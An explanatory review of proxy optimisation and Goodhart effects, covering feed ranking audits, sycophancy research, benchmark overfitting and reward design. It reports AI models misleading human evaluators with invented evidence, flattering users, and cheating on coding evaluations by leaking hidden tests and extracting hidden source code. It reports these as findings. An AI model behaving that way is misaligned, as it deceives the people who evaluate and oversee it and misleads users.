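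### How a feed ranks posts by engagement

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review, about 42 million people use Twitter (now X) each day. They write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred. The company earns money from advertising, so it wants people to stay on the site, but that aim is too vague to settle which post to show next. Platforms therefore rank posts by predicted engagement:

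1. The platform removes illegal posts and picks a set of candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows.
2. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to react in particular ways. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten reactions, including reposting, replying and staying on the post for at least two minutes.
3. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
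4. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed, with advertisements between them.

The weights that a feed algorithm gives to different kinds of engagement can determine which posts rank highest. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.335. The same user has only a 5% chance of liking an insulting political post, but a 2% chance of replying with an objection. That post scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.59, so it appears above the photo.

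### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the ranking also gave people posts they wanted to see.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, to show what that person would have seen without ranking by engagement.

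Each participant then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

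| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also favoured tweets that were hostile to the reader's political opponents (+0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets it chose (−0.17). Milli and colleagues had predicted both results. They had also expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since a platform wants people to come back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions.

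The bottom row of the table is the closest measure of V. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, a gain equivalent to moving up only about two places in a group of 100. But for political tweets, the ranking did worse than no ranking, with a drop of about seven places. The overall gain most likely came from tweets on other subjects.

These results also show that the extra anger didn't come simply from people following angry accounts, since the newest-first feed was less angry. Demand for angry political posts doesn't explain it either, since people said they wanted the political posts chosen by the ranking less than those in the newest-first feed.

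The audit recorded only one moment in each person's use of Twitter, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effect on feelings towards opponents may fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changes to the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

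### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement is a poor proxy for what users want, a platform could ask users which posts they want more of and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets the user had rated.

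Users were bound to prefer this feed, because the researchers chose its tweets using the same answers they used to measure preference. The other outcomes are more informative. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement ranking, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common as before. Users' stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, and they leave out the value many people place on hearing from those who disagree with them.

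A small change to the method reduced this side effect. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had chosen among them at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than in the other feeds. These results came from a pool of about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A platform could search a much larger pool, which might contain civil posts from the other side.

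A platform can follow users' stated wishes without losing engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on ranking at seven major platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in the ranking can improve the rate at which users return. They also cite a Twitter experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce likes and shares.

### Likes, reposts and replies

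Epstein and colleagues used a broader measure of V. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model then identified which of these values each post in their feeds expressed. For each user, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists of the values are in the same order, −1 if they are in opposite orders and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

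Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts did not match what people said they valued.

| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
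| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A negative figure in the first row means that the ranking shifted the feed away from users' values, compared with showing them everything from the accounts they followed. The feed as a whole did not necessarily oppose their values, because the ranking chose from posts that mostly matched them. In a repeat of the study, the figure was similar for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

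The remaining rows suggest a reason. Likes and reposts are good proxies for what people say they value, but replies are not, because people also reply to posts they object to. A ranking that weights replies heavily will then show people more posts they object to, which leads to more replies. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their evidence on replies is limited. They had 961 reactions to labelled posts from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of reactions.

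Their measure of V is also less direct than asking people about each post, since someone who values caring for others may not want to read posts about it. But if the explanation is right, the direction of divergence on X depends more on which kind of engagement the company counts than on whether it uses engagement.

### The chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew

Chatbot companies can learn from approval more directly, because users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions.

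In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

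A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, so training makes flattery more likely.

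Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of areas such as maths, coding and conversation looked good, as did those of a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users in the trial seemed to like the model.

That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, which are much the same signals the new training had rewarded. The trial could therefore confirm that U had risen, but it was a poor check on V.

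OpenAI judged the update worse overall than the version it replaced. But the company published no figures for V and had changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the harm came from the ratings. The case also doesn't show that approval is a useless proxy. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user approval was one of several considerations in its training more generally.

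### Approval and correct answers

V is much easier to measure when a question has a right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with reward signals that imitated human judgments. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

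After training, people approved of the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 41% to 65% in one of the two set-ups with stories. The model in that set-up had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, while the programming model wrote code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but was harder to read.

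This result is weaker evidence that approval diverges from correctness than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that training had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the story at all, so training could reward an answer for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was.

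Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two set-ups with stories, using a newer language model that reasoned step by step, and gave both models the whole story. The proxy's score rose as before, but accuracy also rose, from 49%, which is no better than guessing between two options, to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving the models the whole story.

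The replication left out human evaluators and the programming task, but the researchers found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original study's first author defended the limited information, saying that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can encourage a model to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens.

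The two versions of the experiment suggest that the direction depends partly on how the model can win approval. When the model could not find the right answer, it could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive, but when it could find it, correct answers also scored well, and U and V rose together.

### Flattering chatbots and their users

OpenAI withdrew its update too soon for anyone to measure its lasting effects, but several experiments have since compared flattering chatbots with others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed what some participants had done and disapproved of what others had done.

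People whom the chatbot endorsed rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those with the flattering chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

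The study had no neutral chatbot, so the gap could mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise or that criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people tended to take supposedly neutral answers as approval. It is also unclear whether more apology is always better, since some people in real conflicts are right to stand firm. Two further experiments gave similar results using invented conflicts in which other people had judged the participant's side to be wrong.

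*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which offered several points of view without taking sides. For three weeks, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. Those with the flattering chatbot consistently felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards.

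Outside those conversations, the effects were small. Satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a statistically significant difference. But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, felt equally understood by them and were equally open to the possibility that they were wrong. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person more than one with a neutral chatbot did. This suggests some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' study may have come from the critical chatbot, although the questions differed between the two studies.

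Users may still choose flattery after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabeled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Approval may not increase indefinitely with flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their satisfaction with an objective assistant at 3.76 out of 5 and with an ordinary one at 4.41, but their ratings of two deliberately flattering versions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary one. If this is typical, a company that pursues approval will avoid objective assistants but gain little approval by making an ordinary one more flattering. Flattery can also hinder learning. In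 *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners who solved problems with a less flattering chatbot corrected more of their mistaken beliefs than those who used a very flattering one.

### Whether there is a true value to diverge from

These studies treat a survey answer, a stated value or a later outcome as closer to what people really want than a click or a thumbs-up. One objection from AI alignment research is that there is no fact about what a person really wants, and therefore no V. On this view, people do not have a list of values stored in their heads. Anyone inferring a person's values must decide which circumstances to observe them in, what to do when their words and actions conflict, and how to extend their preferences to situations they have never faced. Different decisions lead to different models of the person's values, which sometimes conflict, and no single set of decisions is correct.

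One reply is that this shows only that the true value, V, is hard to find. Another is that warnings about proxies assume V exists because that is the easiest case for a designer. If pursuing a proxy goes wrong even then, the designer's task is no easier when V doesn't exist. This second reply may justify the warnings, but it doesn't support claims about direction, because without V we can say only that an outcome got worse by a particular standard.

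Suppose someone spends two minutes arguing with a political post and then says in a survey that they want fewer like it. If we judge by the survey answer, the engagement ranking served them badly, but if we judge by their behaviour, a ranking based on surveys would. Milli and colleagues point out that economists have often trusted behaviour more, because what people say may not predict what they do.

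One reason to give the survey more weight is that someone answering it can consider that they enjoyed the argument and still say no, whereas a click doesn't measure what they would think later. But a quick answer about one tweet involves little thought, and on reflection the same person might regret a feed that had removed their opponents.

The objection therefore changes how to report the results. Each needs a standard and a starting point, and the direction can change with either.

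| What someone pursued | Standard for V | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement on Twitter | Users' wish to see such posts, all subjects | Newest posts first | Very small gain |
| Engagement on Twitter | The same, political posts only | Newest posts first | Net loss |
| Engagement on X | Users' stated values | All posts from followed accounts | Net loss for Democrats, about zero for Republicans |
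| Approval of GPT-4o's answers | OpenAI's later judgment | The previous version | Net loss, size unknown |
| Approval of answers about shortened stories | Correct answers | The model before training | Almost no change |
| Reward-model score with whole stories | Correct answers | The model before training | Large gain |

The flattery experiments do not fit in the table because the researchers told the chatbots to flatter instead of training them on approval. The experiments show what users may lose if pursuing approval leads to flattery, but they do not measure how often it does.

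None of these results can count as reverse Goodhart, because no study put U and V on a common scale. The studies also did not measure V at several levels of pressure, so the gains might have turned into losses under greater pressure.

The objection is weakest where a person who knew the facts would judge the same way immediately and on reflection. The evaluators who approved wrong answers, for example, were trying to find the right ones and would have changed their minds if someone had shown them the mistake. The objection is strongest for political posts and personal advice, where someone can know all the facts and still want one thing in the moment and another on reflection.

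## Benchmarks and flawed training signals in machine learning

AI developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, to measure what their systems can do. The benchmark score is the proxy U, and the true value V is a capability, such as recognising objects in photographs or solving mathematical problems. Researchers can often put U and V on the same scale by collecting new problems of the same kind and counting correct answers on both sets. None of the studies of engagement and approval did this, so machine learning offers a better chance of finding a reverse Goodhart effect, in which V rises faster than U.

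Only some of these studies' findings can carry over to human values. The studies can show how selection on an imperfect test works and how a faulty reward affects a system that learns from it. But a capability is much simpler than what people value. Nobody can have too much accuracy in the way they can have too much of a drug, and a test of accuracy doesn't record what anyone gave up to get it. A capability also isn't good in itself, since people can use it to do harm. So if a capability keeps rising when people optimize a proxy for it, that is weak evidence that human welfare would do the same.

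### Overfitting

In 2022 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, argued that optimizing a proxy too far generally produces much worse results on the actual goal than doing nothing would have. He was generalizing from overfitting. A developer wants a system that labels new photographs correctly, but can train it only on photographs that already have labels. At first the system improves on both the training photographs and new ones. Later it starts to fit accidental details of the training photographs, and its performance on new ones stops improving and often gets worse with further training, even though its training score is still rising.

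Sohl-Dickstein illustrated the problem by fitting curves to ten points. A model with 4 adjustable numbers was too simple to pass through every point, but it followed them roughly. A model with 10 could pass through all of them only by swinging wildly in between, so its predictions for new points were terrible. A model with 10,000 also passed through all ten, but stayed smooth. Both larger models scored perfectly on the proxy, fitting the ten points, but only the one with 10 adjustable numbers failed at the goal of predicting new ones. The damage therefore depended on the model's size relative to the amount of data, and Sohl-Dickstein lists making the model bigger among the remedies.

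He extended the claim to schools, science and politics by analogy, without measuring U and V there. The Indian bonus scheme is a counterexample at moderate pressure, since scores also rose in subjects that earned teachers no bonus.

### A decade of testing on the same photographs

A whole research field can also overfit. Developers don't train their systems on a benchmark's test photographs, but they keep the versions that score well on them, and other researchers build on those versions. After enough rounds, the top-scoring systems might be good at those particular photographs and little else.

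Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new photographs for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and labelling instructions as the original teams. They then tested a wide range of old and recent systems on both the original and the new photographs. The table shows four of these systems.

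| Benchmark | System | Accuracy, old photographs | Accuracy, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | An early method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | The best system | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | The best system | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every system did worse on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the systems ranked in almost the same order, and the better ones lost less accuracy. The better of the two CIFAR-10 systems in the table scored 12.8 points higher than the other on the old photographs and 22.4 points higher on the new ones.

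Across all the systems, accuracy on the new photographs rose roughly in a straight line with accuracy on the old ones, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). A slope above 1 means each extra point on the old photographs came with more than one extra point on the new ones. If years of selection had fitted the systems to the old photographs, later systems should have gained less on the new ones, and the slope would have been below 1.

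This doesn't meet the definition of reverse Goodhart, because U and V didn't agree at the start. It looks similar because V started well below U and then partly caught up.

The slope also depends on the scale, as does any claim that one quantity rises "faster" than another. Measuring the proportional reduction in errors instead of the increase in correct answers reverses the comparison. The best CIFAR-10 system made about one-ninth as many errors as the early method on the old photographs and about one-sixth as many on the new ones.

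Recht and colleagues found that their data fitted a straight line better on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. They offer a simple model of why this might be. Suppose each system has a skill s, and the photographs in a test vary in difficulty around an average μ with standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a percentage. If the new photographs are harder on average but vary just as much, every system drops by the same amount on the probit scale. An invented drop of 0.5 gives these results:

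| Old test, probit scale | Old test, accuracy | New test, probit scale | New test, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 84% | 0.5 | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 1.5 | 93% |

Scores on both tests rise by 1 on the probit scale at each step. The last step adds 14 percentage points on the old test and 24 on the new one, because scores on the old test are already closer to 100%. The real CIFAR-10 results are similar. The early method and the best system are 1.08 apart on the probit scale on both sets of photographs, so the gain no longer looks larger on the new set. The two ImageNet systems are 0.79 apart on the old photographs and 0.74 apart on the new ones.

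Harder photographs probably also explain why accuracy dropped. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues asked online workers to pick the photographs that showed a given object, and built three test sets from the answers. In the first set, workers had picked the photographs about as often as those in the original test, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on that test. It was 3.2 points lower on the second set, where at least 70% of workers had picked each photograph, and 2.1 points higher on the third, which used only the most frequently picked photographs. All three sets had correct labels, so a small change in how photographs were selected could turn a drop in accuracy into a gain.

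The researchers couldn't rule out that selection had inflated every system's score by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. They did rule out the most worrying pattern, in which scores on the old test keep rising while real ability stalls or falls. That pattern may be absent because developers choose among fairly similar systems, so selection has little opportunity to pick one that fits the test by accident. Choosing among systems this way applies much weaker pressure than training directly on a proxy, which is what Sohl-Dickstein had in mind.

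### Random rewards that raised scores

A more surprising candidate comes from training language models to solve mathematical problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with worse and worse ones. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before RLVR training, it solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

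| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Other models responded very differently. The table compares four of them. Its last column shows the results when the researchers, instead of training each model, made it begin its answer with a statement that it would use the programming language Python.

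| Model | MATH-500 before training | Effect of random or wrong rewards | Effect of starting with Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | Large gains | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | Clear gain from the wrong-answer reward | −19.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | Little gain, or a loss | −21.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | Roughly flat | −1.2 |

The Python column suggests an explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 96%. Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it wrote code, and most of its improvement came from writing less of it. In both cases, training seems to have strengthened a useful habit the model already had. The Llama and OLMo2 models in the table either never wrote code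 or were less accurate when they did, so they had no such habit to strengthen.

Random rewards can strengthen habits because of a detail in the training algorithm, GRPO. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how far an update can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. A token that starts at 50% can move between 40% and 60%, so the limit blocks rises and falls equally. For a token at 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%, but no probability can reach 102%, so the limit only blocks falls. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but because the limit blocks some falls, likely tokens drift upwards. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

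Another hypothesis is that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is largely sound, and that a model can earn the reward only by working its way to a definite answer.

### Whether the models got better at mathematics

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen models had seen the MATH-500 benchmark during their original training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

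Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that the problems could not have been in any model's training data. Training on these with accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's performance.

They also found that some of the original gain did not come from better mathematics. The Qwen model did much worse when each question was in the standard chat format, which it hadn't learned to use. Much of the apparent progress came from the model learning that format and returning to the accuracy it already had without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several studies, including this one. They argue that a trained model should at least beat what the same model achieves before training when its prompt includes a few worked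 examples.

The leak probably explains much of the gain, but the arithmetic test doesn't show how much. Long random sums differ from the problems in MATH-500, and a model might have useful habits for one and not the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and emphasises how training concentrates a model's answers on fewer possibilities. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal layers and supports the leak explanation, arguing that such rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Both explanations can be true, because a memorised answer is also one the model is already likely to produce.

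Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training cutoff, fit the sceptical reading. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In a summary revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

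The result is therefore a poor example of reverse Goodhart. A random reward averages one half whatever the model does, so the proxy never rose, and it had never agreed with mathematical ability in any ordinary range. If V is the MATH-500 score, it rose for reasons unrelated to the proxy. It makes more sense to treat the score as another proxy for mathematical ability. The leak then produced a shortfall, because the score rose much more than the ability did.

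### When a checker can't see how the model got its answer

RLVR checks only the final answer, so a sound proof and an invented one earn the same reward if they end with the same number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* builds a general explanation on this point, which it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It has three parts:

- Any reward squeezes many things people care about into one score, so very different behaviours can earn the same score.
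- Strong training pushes the model towards whichever of these behaviours is cheapest to produce.
- The model and the system that scores it adapt to each other during training, which can make blind spots permanent.

The survey sorts the resulting shortcuts into four levels. A model can exaggerate surface features such as length, reach the right answer without reasoning (for example, by memorising answers), exploit the biases of whoever judges it, or tamper with the test itself.

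The hypothesis predicts harm only when the shortcut is easier than the real work, which is not always the case. Wu and colleagues used random arithmetic problems, which left the model nothing to memorise, and rewarding accurate final answers improved the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on correct answers first increased the model's use of code, then reduced it as the model became more accurate without code. They interpreted this as a sign of real learning.

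### Tests that reject correct answers

Benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems based on real faults in public software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Three software engineers had screened each problem for unfair tests. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit.

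According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem could be solved only by giving a new function a particular name, which the description never mentioned.
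- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one case they covered three separate faults, but the description covered only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These faults make the score understate the model's real ability. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates the score. It used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the option from the software's release notes.

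The balance between the two errors probably changes as models improve. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that wrote good code but had no inside knowledge might score no higher than about 84%. As it approached that limit, its ability (V) could keep rising while its score (U) stayed the same. This divergence would be in the favourable direction, although pursuing the score would not have caused it. Any score well above the limit would have to come mostly from memory or luck. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in programming ability, and stopped reporting results on it.

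OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it had similar faults. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, again with errors in both directions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

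### Scoring a model that cheats

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound, evaluators have to decide what counts as solving them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's programming ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating METR had found in any public model on its standard set-up.

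METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

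| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success overestimates that ability if it couldn't. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

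METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at programming and research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published evaluation, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

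## How selection on a noisy proxy produces divergence

When people choose the option with the highest proxy score U, they tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. This happens whatever they value, so it might explain why proxies so often disappoint without any special assumption about human values. How much it explains depends on the proxy's error, which is the difference between U and the true value V. If the error is unrelated to V, selection makes V fall short of U and can make V decline from a peak, but it can't bring V below the average V of the available options.

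### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even though every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero. They call this the optimiser's curse.

Suppose three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, the average disappointment rises to 1.54.

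Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates. A's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

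The curse gets weaker as the options become easier to tell apart. The table shows this for three options evenly spaced in value. It uses the figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction because their original article gave too low a figure, 0.22, for the disappointment at a gap of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
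| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

It is also weaker when the estimates share errors. If a company overestimates how much oil a field contains, it overestimates the value of every plan for developing the field, so their ranking changes little.

Someone who is disappointed by their choice may still have chosen well. When the options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the option chosen using the estimates is worth about 0.7 on average. That is less than the roughly 1.2 the person expected, but much better than the average of 0 from picking at random.

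### Noisy measurements and forecasts

Gao and colleagues' formula for normally distributed noise gives the rate at which V rises with U. Suppose V is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the proxy is U = V + e, where e is independent normal noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. V then accounts for 80% of U's variance of 1.25, so each extra unit of U brings 0.8 units of V on average. An option with U = 3 has an expected V of 2.4 and an expected noise of 0.6.

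For Armstrong's mirror image, V′ = 2U − V, the same option has an expected value of 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, and the expected value rises by 1.2 for each unit of U.

In an intermediate case, V equals U plus independent noise. U is then an unbiased forecast of V, like a good weather forecast, where it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Choosing the option with the highest U produces no disappointment on average.

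| Type of proxy | Rise in the true value per unit of U | Expected true value at U = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The value plus noise (V) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| An unbiased forecast | 1 | 3 |
| An overcautious forecast (V′) | 1.2 | 3.6 |

What matters is how the error, X = U − V, changes as U rises:

rise in V per unit of U = 1 − Cov(X, U) / Var(U).

The covariance, Cov(X, U), is positive if the error tends to be larger when U is high. If a proxy is the value plus independent noise, the covariance is always positive, because the noise is part of U. In the example it is 0.25, which gives 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. The covariance is zero for an unbiased forecast, but it is negative for V′, because U underestimates the highest-scoring options the most.

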